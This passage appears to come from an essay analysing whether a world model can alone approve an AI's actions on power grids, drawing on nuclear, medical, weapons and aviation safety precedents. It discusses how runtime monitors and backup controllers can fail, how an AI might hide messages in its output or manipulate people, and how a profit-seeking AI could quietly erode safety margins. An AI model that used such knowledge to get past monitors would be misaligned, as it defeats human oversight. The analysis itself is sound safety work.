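The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has no equivalent limit on claims for software. Since 1993 its policy has required applicants to assume that a common fault disables a digital protection system during each accident the plant must withstand. If the fault could disable a safety function, the applicant must provide a diverse means of protection that the same fault is unlikely to affect. As with the aviation rule, engineers assume the failure and check whether the plant would stay safe.

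In 2023 the NRC expanded the policy to let applicants argue that a common fault adds so little to the plant's overall risk that a diverse automatic system is unnecessary. The NRC still normally expects the control room to have displays and manual controls that do not depend on the digital system.

This flexibility is defensible because a second protection system costs money, needs maintenance and can cause trouble by acting when it should not. But estimating the risk requires a probability for the common software fault, and nobody can measure that probability when it is very small. Applicants can avoid this problem by showing that the risk is low even if the digital system always fails, but then something else is protecting the plant and the digital system is not the only safeguard.

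### A sole barrier that regulators accept

The steel vessel around a reactor's core is the clearest exception to the preference for a second safeguard. If it broke open, the plant's other systems might be unable to cool the core, and nobody can put a spare vessel around the first. ONR's draft principles accept such components if the operator can show that gross failure is so unlikely that the design need not allow for it.

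The metal in these "highest reliability" components must be as free of defects as possible and must tolerate any that remain. Operators need evidence that covers the most demanding conditions the vessel could meet. ONR also wants metal components to fail gradually and predictably, and asks operators to estimate how long a growing defect would take to become dangerous after inspectors could first detect it. Even so, it advises operators to avoid relying on claims of extremely high structural integrity where possible.

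The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) acknowledges that engineers often cannot calculate a plausible failure frequency for major metal components. It therefore accepts such a component as the sole barrier against a very serious accident without a demonstrated failure rate. This suggests that a safeguard can be acceptable even when nobody can measure how often it fails. ONR's approach is probably a better precedent for a gatekeeper than anything in the rules for software.

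However, the kind of evidence available for a steel vessel may not be available for a world model. Engineers can test samples of the same steel until they break and examine the vessel itself with ultrasound. Cracks usually grow slowly enough for inspectors to find them, but an error in a world model may give no such warning.

### Approving an implant on simulation alone

The last question at the FDA's January 2024 webinar was whether a company could get approval for a class III device using only computational models if clinical testing was impractical. This case almost exactly matches the highest-risk cell. Class III is the FDA's highest risk class and includes replacement heart valves.

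Pathmanathan said the answer would probably depend on the case. Donaldson thought it was possible in theory but called it "a hard road to travel" and said the company would need to consult the reviewers at length about how to demonstrate enough credibility. As an example of the easier hybrid approach, he recalled a mock submission that used Bayesian statistics to combine data from real and simulated patients. Their colleague Kenneth Aycock said modelling could be useful for every class of device, because its impact depends on the context of use, but agreed that the bar for this question would be high.

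A hybrid trial is easier partly because the real patients can show that the model is wrong. Suppose a trial has 100 real patients and 200 simulated ones. If the real patients have twice as many complications as the simulation predicted, the statisticians can give the simulated patients less weight or ignore them. If all the patients were simulated, the statisticians could not detect the problem from the trial.

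These were spoken answers to a general question, and nobody on the panel named a device that had won approval this way. Still, the FDA's specialists did not rule it out, which is significant. They can leave the possibility open because the FDA can act on reports of the first injuries. The designers of a world model could take the answer as permission to try the same approach, but the panel did not say what evidence would be sufficient.

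### Nuclear weapons without nuclear tests

The United States conducted more than a thousand explosive nuclear tests before stopping in 1992. Its three weapons laboratories still have to judge whether the country's nuclear weapons would work and whether they would remain safe in an accident. Each year the laboratories' directors assess every type of weapon in the stockpile. They report their conclusions to the President through the Secretaries of Energy and Defense, and must say whether resolving any problem would require a nuclear test.

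The laboratories use a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties. Pilch (2007), in *Verification & Validation*, a presentation from Sandia National Laboratories, reduces it to a ratio:

CF = M / U

*M* is the margin between the weapon's predicted performance and the point at which it would fail a requirement, and *U* is the uncertainty in that margin. A ratio *M*/*U* well above one is reassuring, but if the ratio is below one, the uncertainty is larger than the margin and the weapon could fail the requirement.

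One of Pilch's examples shows simulated temperatures over ten minutes for two safety components, a strong link and a weak link. The strong link blocks the signals that would set off the weapon. The weapon cannot detonate without the weak link, which should fail before the strong link in a fire. Suppose the simulation predicts, to use invented numbers, that the weak link will fail after six minutes and the strong link after nine, a margin of three minutes. If the uncertainty is one minute, the ratio of margin to uncertainty is 3, but if it is four minutes, the ratio is 0.75 and the strong link might fail first.

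Simulation is only part of the evidence for these judgements. The laboratories also have records from the old nuclear tests. They set off conventional explosives around substitute materials, experiment with plutonium without reaching a self-sustaining chain reaction, and take weapons apart to look for ageing. Pilch's diagram of the decision process shows simulation combined with tests and experiments, and peer reviewers challenging the conclusions.

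The weapons in the stockpile are based on designs that the laboratories tested in nuclear explosions before 1992. The simulations mainly have to predict how ageing and replacement parts have changed the weapons since then. Simulation therefore has a large influence, though well short of total, and its influence grows as the weapons change. Even at the top level of Sandia's maturity model, in the version that Pilch presented, validation includes a test of the full system.

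The ratio can mislead because *U* includes only the uncertainties that somebody has thought of, and a gatekeeper would have the same weakness. The predicted yield for Castle Bravo was 6.5 megatons, with an uncertainty of 0.5. If the test site had been safe up to 10 megatons (an invented limit), the margin would have been 3.5 megatons and the ratio a reassuring 7, but the bomb produced 15 megatons.

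The laboratories rely on simulation to judge whether a weapon would explode when ordered to. If they wrongly conclude that it would, the country has a weaker deterrent than it thinks, but may have years to discover and correct the problem. An accidental nuclear explosion would be an immediate catastrophe, so the designers install physical barriers against it, such as strong links and weak links. They use simulation to check how these barriers behave in a fire, but not to replace them.

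### Where the comparison with a world model breaks down

None of these cases involves a model that alone approves an action whose failure would be immediately catastrophic. The FDA's panel thought something close to this was possible but gave no example. Where regulators do accept a sole safeguard, such as a reactor vessel, they have physical evidence about that particular object. These are good reasons to avoid the highest-risk cell, but gatekeepers differ from reactors and aircraft in ways that could make the precedents too strict or too lenient.

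A reactor protection system has a narrower task than a world model. It monitors a limited set of measurements, and its main response, shutting down the reactor, is almost always safe. ONR wants designers to keep such systems simple. A world model has to predict the effects of whatever an AI proposes, and refusing the action is not always safe. The FAA asks manufacturers to go through an aircraft's functions systematically and identify how each could fail. Nobody could draw up a comparable list for an AI that is free to invent new kinds of action.

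The number of decisions makes the British limit much harder to live with. Suppose designers could claim that their gatekeeper approves only one in 10,000 of the catastrophic actions an AI proposes. If nothing else would stop those actions, and people will tolerate a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe per year, the AI may propose only

10⁻⁶ / 10⁻⁴ = 0.01

catastrophic actions a year, or one a century. At a million proposals a year, that is one in 100 million. Reactors can manage with modest claims because engineers design the rest of the plant so that the protection system rarely has to act. To manage with the same claim, the gatekeeper's designers would have to show that the AI was already extremely safe before anyone checked its proposals, and the gatekeeper was supposed to make that unnecessary.

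The scale of the possible harm is a reason for stricter rules. The FAA forbids single failures that could kill two people, so it would be strange to apply a looser rule to an action that could kill billions. After the second 737 MAX crash, regulators around the world grounded the plane until Boeing had changed the design. That kind of correction might not be possible after a loss of control over AI.

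Supporters of gatekeepers could reply that AI is more like the weapons stockpile than a new aircraft. If dangerous AI systems are coming anyway and nobody can safely test their most consequential actions, people may have to rely on a model because they have nothing better. This argument could justify using a world model as one of several safeguards even if its error rate is unknown, but it supports using the model alone less strongly. The weapons laboratories had results from more than a thousand nuclear explosions before testing ended, whereas a world model would have no such record for actions that nobody has taken.

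## Lowering influence or consequence instead of raising credibility

Safety regulators who distrust a single safeguard usually want a different design, not just more evidence for the old one. The ASME procedure allows the same response. *V&V for Computational Modeling for Medical Devices*, a set of slides from the subcommittee behind the standard, says that engineers who cannot achieve their credibility plan might need to redefine the model's context of use. Redefining it changes the model risk and therefore the credibility the model needs.

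Redefining the context of use differs from lowering goals to suit the available evidence, as Park and Lee did with some of their goals. A manufacturer that cannot validate a simulation as the only evidence for an implant might add a bench test. The requirement then falls because the decision depends less on the simulation. Likewise, a new context of use for a gatekeeper is legitimate only if it changes what the gatekeeper may approve or what else could stop a bad action.

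Lowering the influence or the consequence in this way moves the world model out of the highest-risk cell. That may be a good outcome, but it does not show that any model could meet the cell's requirement. Designers can also require a weaker claim from the model, or compare the gatekeeper with the alternatives instead of with a fixed limit, but neither changes the model's influence or the consequence of an error.

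### Monitors and backup controllers

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the simplex architecture, a common way to lower a controller's influence. A complex primary controller, which engineers may not have fully verified, normally runs the system. If a monitor detects an imminent breach of a safety limit, it switches control to a backup controller. In Auto GCAS, which prevents aircraft from flying into the ground, the backup is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the plane and pulls it up.

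The monitor has to check whether the system could still recover after the next command, not only whether the next moment is safe. A car travelling at 100 km/h towards a wall one metre away is still undamaged, but no brakes could stop it in time.

In the original simplex design, engineers must prove beforehand that the backup controller is safe, which can be very hard. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove this requirement by checking each recovery plan while the system runs:

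1. The primary controller proposes a command.
2. The backup controller proposes a sequence that starts with that command and ends in a state where the system can safely remain, such as a drone on the ground.
3. A decision module uses a model of the system to check the whole sequence.
4. If the sequence passes, the module stores it and carries out the first command. If it fails, or the check takes too long, the module continues with the last sequence that passed.

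The module replaces a safe sequence only with another safe one, so the system can always recover, whatever the two controllers propose. In a simulation of F-16 aircraft crossing a circle, neural networks alone steered two planes into a collision. With the decision module, 15 aircraft crossed while staying at least 1,500 feet apart.

For a grid, the equivalent rule would be to approve a switching operation only if the gatekeeper already has a checked plan for making the grid safe afterwards. This is better than judging each operation in isolation. But while a drone can land and a car can stop at the roadside, shutting down the grid is the accident the rule is meant to prevent. The recovery plan therefore has to keep the grid running, which is much harder to verify.

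The safety proof also assumes that the decision module has an accurate model. Mehmood and colleagues do not consider this overly burdensome because traditional control theory makes the same assumption. That seems fair for aircraft, whose motion engineers understand well. But if a gatekeeper used one world model both to approve actions and to check recovery plans, the model's influence would still be total. If the model misrepresented how generators control voltage, the gatekeeper could approve both an unsafe operation and a recovery plan that would not work.

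Measurements from the real grid provide independent evidence. In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Ammann recommends a monitor that compares observations with the model's predictions and falls back to more conservative control if they disagree. For example, if the model predicts 405 kilovolts after an operation but sensors measure 418, the monitor can halt further operations and reverse the last one, even if the cause of the mismatch is unknown.

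Such a monitor lowers the model's influence only if the disagreement appears early enough for recovery. If the first sign of trouble is a cascade of generators disconnecting within seconds, a recovery plan that takes five minutes is too slow. For actions that can fail this quickly, the world model still has nearly total influence.

Designers could also monitor the AI itself, but this could become harder as AI systems grow more capable. The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* examines this possibility using 25 expert interviews.

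### What a second barrier is worth

Suppose that a gatekeeper wrongly approves one in 10,000 of the dangerous actions an AI proposes, which is the best rate that Britain's nuclear regulator would let an operator claim for a computer system. A monitor then misses one in 10,000 of the dangerous actions. If the two fail independently, the chance that both fail is

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸

Now suppose that 1% of each barrier's failures have a shared cause, such as a faulty voltage sensor on which both rely. The chance becomes

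0.01 × 10⁻⁴ + (0.99 × 10⁻⁴)² ≈ 10⁻⁶

The two barriers now fail together about a hundred times as often. Nearly all of the risk comes from the shared cause, so fixing the other faults in either barrier would barely reduce it.

In the earlier condition *n·q·w* ≤ *T*, *w* is the chance that nothing else stops an action the model has wrongly approved. The shared cause raises *w* from one in 10,000 to about one in a hundred. The table shows the effect of this increase for a million actions a year and a tolerable yearly risk of one in a million. Its last column applies the rule of three.

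| Second barrier | *w* | Largest allowed *q* | Testing without a dangerous false approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10⁻¹² | 3 million years |
| Monitor with independent failures | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁸ | 300 years |
| Same monitor, 1% shared cause | about 10⁻² | about 10⁻¹⁰ | about 30,000 years |

A monitor also makes testing safer. When it catches a false approval, engineers learn of the world model's error without anyone being hurt.

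A 300-year test is still too long. Another independent monitor that missed one dangerous action in a hundred would cut the test to three years, which is feasible. But if the shared cause disabled this monitor too, the test would still take about 30,000 years, and more monitors with the same weakness would not shorten it.

### How often separate programs fail together

The 1% figure is an assumption, but the experiment that Butler and Finelli cited gives some idea of whether it is realistic. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and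 Leveson ran all the programs on a million more.

Of the 27 programs, 23 gave correct results more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But on 1,255 inputs, more than one program failed. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would predict about 126 such inputs. In the most striking case, a program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from California failed on all of them. The Californian program failed on fewer than one in a thousand inputs overall, so by chance the two would probably never have failed on the same input.

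The shared mistakes came from misconceptions about mathematics, not from ambiguities in the specification. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which can give a different answer after a computer rounds the numbers. More than one student overlooked a way three points can lie on a straight line. Two teams modelling a power grid separately could also make the same tempting simplification.

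Adding a second program still helped a lot. The published counts imply that an average program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, while an average pair failed together on about 13. That is a 54-fold improvement, though independent failures would have given nearly 2,000-fold. When one program failed, another chosen at random also failed almost 2% of the time. For a gatekeeper and its monitor, assuming that only 1% of failures have a shared cause may therefore be slightly optimistic, unless the two differ more than these programs did.

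Knight and Leveson warn that their result may not extend to other applications, and their programs had at most about 1,000 lines. Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accuse them of making inaccurate statements about it. The dispute has limited bearing on a gatekeeper, because the gatekeeper's designers would need evidence that failures are independent, and doubts about one experiment do not provide any.

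Running several versions has become popular again. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that cost used to be a major obstacle, but that people have started to experiment with many versions now that language models have made programs cheap to write. A developer could soon have 27 world models for little more than the price of one. But if the same AI wrote them all, they might share the same errors.

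### A barrier simple enough to be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a better argument for multiplying two probabilities. They pair a complex channel, whose failure rate engineers measure by testing, with one so simple that it may contain no dangerous faults. The idea came from the Sizewell B reactor, which has a software-based protection system of about 100,000 lines of code and a far simpler secondary system.

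Assessors estimate the chance *p*A that the complex channel fails in a given emergency. For the simple channel, they estimate the chance *p*B that it has any fault that could ever cause a failure. Whether it has such a fault does not change from one emergency to the next. If the two probabilities are known, the complex channel's failure in a particular emergency therefore says nothing about whether the simple channel is perfect, and

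P(both fail) ≤ *p*A × *p*B

This holds even if some emergencies are much harder than others, a difference that makes ordinary programs fail together. It also holds in the worst case, where an imperfect simple channel fails every time the complex one does.

In practice nobody knows the two probabilities exactly, and a misunderstanding of what the system should do could affect both channels. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term *C* for common causes, so the limit is approximately *C* + *p*A × *p*B. If *p*A and *p*B are both one in 10,000, their product is 10⁻⁸. They suggest a cautious value of 10⁻⁵ for *C*, which makes the total about a thousand times the product. They concede that this may be too conservative and think 10⁻⁷, still ten times the product, could be plausible for common causes alone.

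A world model is far too complex to be the possibly perfect channel. A device that caps the flow on a power line at a fixed number of megawatts might qualify. Engineers could prove that its software enforces the limit, and the proof would need far fewer assumptions about the outside world than a proof about the whole grid. Formal verification may therefore be more useful for the gatekeeper's monitor than for its approvals.

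However, even a perfect monitor helps only if it checks the right property. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying to London stopped because the tanks that fed them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate computer monitored the fuel level, but the warning system ignored its alarm unless both of the main fuel computers had failed, and one of them had a fault that the system did not count as a failure. Littlewood and Rushby suggest monitoring how fuel is distributed among the tanks, which would have revealed the problem much earlier.

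A monitor can also cause harm by acting when it should not. On an American Airlines flight in 1997, the plane was rolling so fast that a monitor classified the readings as faulty and triggered a reset, which blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover from a stall. If a grid monitor handed control to the backup at the wrong moment, it might cause a blackout that the original action would not have.

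### Small, short and reversible actions

Designers can lower the consequence of an error by limiting what the gatekeeper may approve. Ammann thinks guaranteed-safe AI suits well-understood fields that are not dominated by chaotic dynamics, such as power grids and supply chains. She does not recommend it for making chatbots safe. On a grid, designers could limit the AI to one region, approve its controller for only an hour at a time, or exclude actions that operators cannot undo.

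A shorter period makes prediction easier because forecasting errors usually grow with time. But it may not limit the harm, since a one-second action can start a fire that burns for a week. The proof must cover all the serious effects of an action, or show that the system can still recover when the period ends.

Whether people can reverse an action also depends on how many others they have to reverse. Suppose a crew can undo one switching operation in five minutes. If the AI carries out 100 operations and the world model was wrong about all of them, the crew needs more than eight hours to undo them one by one. The grid might collapse in the first twenty minutes, even though each operation was reversible.

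Small changes can also accumulate. If each action may raise the voltage by 1%, ten actions can raise it by more than 10%, so a limit on the total change is safer than a limit on each step. The black-box simplex design offers similar protection because it checks whether the system can still recover from its current state.

That check catches only what its model represents. An AI might save money by letting the grid run with slightly fewer reserve power stations each month. If the model assumes that the idle stations can always restart, every step looks reversible. But their owners may have dismantled them by the time the operators need the power. An AI that searches for profitable plans could find such a sequence without anyone intending it.

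Many narrow gatekeepers could create a similar problem. Ammann argues that narrow gatekeepers could have wide reach if one workflow produced many separate applications. Suppose a thousand towns each have a gatekeeper whose errors can black out only that town. If they all use the same world model and it is wrong about heatwaves, they could all fail on the same hot afternoon. Grading the consequence of each gatekeeper's errors separately would miss the risk of simultaneous blackouts.

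A series of small permitted actions can together cause a catastrophe. To prevent this, designers need to limit the actions' total effect by means that do not depend on the world model. They could physically restrict how much of the grid the AI controls, or make the AI wait after every few changes until measurements confirm that the grid is stable. If such limits rule out the catastrophic outcomes, the gatekeeper no longer belongs in the highest-risk cell.

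A narrow gatekeeper is also less useful. A commenter on Ammann's post objects that supporters cite well-understood, closed domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but cite the dangers of current or near-future AI to argue that it is important. Ammann answers that securing power grids and water supplies would make it harder for a rogue AI to cause havoc. That would be valuable, but it would not make it safe to let a powerful AI act in the many situations the gatekeeper does not cover.

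### Asking the model only for a bound

In an essay that Ammann quotes, Andrew Dickson objects that proofs will concern only simplified and uncertain representations of the world. His example is the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Its engineers had a guarantee that the onboard software would run as designed, but no proof that the landing would succeed, or even that a defective transistor would not stop the computer.

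Ammann agrees that the guarantees are about a model, but replies that the model can be inexact as long as it is sound, meaning that it includes everything that could really happen. For instance, a model can give a correct upper bound of 50 degrees on a temperature without predicting the temperature itself.

Ammann applies the same idea to viruses. She would check only whether any of a virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell. If none could, the virus could not infect anyone. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, but it would be far easier than simulating an entire human body, which Dickson thinks would be necessary to predict whether a virus is harmful.

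This is a good answer to the claim that the world is too complicated to model. Unlike adding a monitor or narrowing the task, it leaves the gatekeeper in the highest-risk cell and is meant to make the requirement there easier to meet. But the bound is also a claim about the world, so it must be credible too.

Suppose engineers add a safety margin of seven standard deviations to the model's voltage predictions. If the prediction errors follow a bell curve, the true voltage will exceed the prediction by more than this margin roughly once in a trillion predictions. If they follow Student's *t*-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a common alternative in which extreme errors are more likely, this will happen about once in 1,700 predictions. A few thousand recorded disturbances would probably show which of these two curves fits better, but could not show that the bell curve still holds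 for errors far larger than any on record.

Some bounds have much better support, such as the bound that a line with no connection to any power source cannot carry power, whatever the weather. Engineers can also widen a doubtful bound, but if they widen it too far, the gatekeeper will block almost every action. One of Ammann's critics calls it "risible" to claim that sound models can be both feasible and useful. That seems too dismissive if the models are of machinery, but much more reasonable if they are of people.

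To prevent hidden messages in an AI's output, Ammann would require a proof that the AI's solution is the only correct one, so that the AI can convey at most one bit, by either giving the answer or declining. A commenter similarly suggests that people would be safe from manipulation if they received fewer than *N* bits, but admits that nobody knows a good value for *N*. A proof could show that the AI sent fewer than *N* bits, but not that *N* was low enough to prevent manipulation.

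Ammann also describes a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind whose simulation modelled the bat's soft rubber with three extra springs. The simulation was accurate enough for the robot to beat most people, but it had no certified bound on its error. She would use a run-time monitor to detect when the real ball behaved differently from the simulated one. Safety then depends on lowering the model's influence as well as on the error bound.

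### Better than the alternatives, or safe enough

British safety regulators often require operators to make a risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means reducing it until the cost of going further would be out of proportion to the benefit. Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, apply this principle to complex models. They define model risk as the expected cost of using a model, and compare it with the risk of existing practice, which is not zero either. For a given true state *s* of whatever the model is assessing,

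risk = sum over all outputs of P(output | *s*) × cost of the resulting decision

The paper's example is a neural network that looks for defects in X-ray images of welds. In tests on 246 images, the network classed two of 64 cracked welds as sound. The paper compares three procedures: a human inspector checks every image, the network decides alone, or the inspector checks only the images in which the network finds one of the more serious defects. The comparison assumes that the inspector never makes a mistake, which is unrealistic but gives the network the hardest possible test.

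| True state of the weld | Inspector | Network alone | Network, then inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | £350 | £93 | £44 |
| Cracked | £1,350 | £3,156 | £3,441 |

The network saves money on sound welds, but a crack it misses can lead to an expensive failure. If the three types of defect are equally common, the combined procedure has the lowest expected cost when more than about 84.5% of the welds are sound. So on a site with good welders, the procedure with the lowest expected cost would miss some cracks that the inspector would have found.

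Di Francesco and colleagues require operators to show that the remaining risk is tolerable, as well as to minimise expected cost. The tolerability requirement matters much more for a gatekeeper than for a weld. Most weld failures in this example cost around £50,000. If one possible outcome is an irreversible catastrophe, its cost dominates the expected cost, and the result depends on an error rate that nobody can measure.

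Ammann defends guaranteed-safe AI by comparing it with other strategies. Like Dalrymple and colleagues, she points out that every strategy for safe AI depends on assumptions about the world, and she doubts that this one needs more assumptions, or more contentious ones, than the others. Her argument is a good reason to develop world models, but it can show only that a gatekeeper is better than the other strategies.

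For example, suppose the yearly chance of catastrophe is one in 1,000 if an AI runs the grid freely, one in 100,000 if it has a gatekeeper, and one in ten million if human operators run the grid without the AI. The gatekeeper makes the AI a hundred times safer, but if people will tolerate at most one in a million, the risk is still ten times too high. Someone who compares only the two AI systems will choose the gatekeeper and overlook the human operators, the only option of the three that meets the limit.

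Not using the AI can be dangerous too. If the grid had become so complicated that human operators had a one in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the gatekeeper would be the best of the three options, but its risk would still exceed the limit. Using it might then be right, but the people responsible should say that they are accepting an excessive risk because the alternatives are worse, rather than call the gatekeeper safe.

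The same choice arises for each action, since the gatekeeper can refuse it and leave the grid to the backup controller. Ammann's 2026 thesis gives an example of a specification that, like Dalrymple's, limits the probability of harm relative to doing nothing. Each approval therefore compares acting with not acting, but the world model estimates both outcomes. If it overestimates the danger of doing nothing, it may attribute too little of the harm to the action, leading the gatekeeper to approve something it should have refused.

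### Changes to the Safeguarded AI programme

The programme that Dalrymple founded has changed its plans since 2024. In November 2025 it stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI for the gatekeeper workflow, according to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Dalrymple said that frontier models had improved faster than he expected, so many of the capabilities would probably arrive without a dedicated team. He had already thought it more likely than not that ARIA would select none of the applicants.

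By May 2026, Ammann was the programme's director. She writes in her thesis that ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for training AI models into open-source tools for mathematical modelling and verification. She adds that the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, partly because timely international agreement on using gatekeepers has become less likely.

Neither reason concerns the accuracy of world models, and ARIA said in 2025 that its conviction in the programme's vision "remains unchanged". The changes are therefore not evidence that gatekeepers cannot work.

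The programme's initial focus is now cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea in 2025 was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. A proof that a firewall follows its rules depends much less on weather, machinery and human behaviour than a proof that a switching plan is safe.

For physical systems, Ammann describes planning tools that advise people, and automated systems that combine a main controller with a run-time monitor and a backup. Using the model to advise people can lower its influence if they have other evidence and enough time to use it. In the automated systems, engineers would certify the combined behaviour of all three parts. If the backup's certificate depended on the same world model as the main controller's, a single error in that model could invalidate both.
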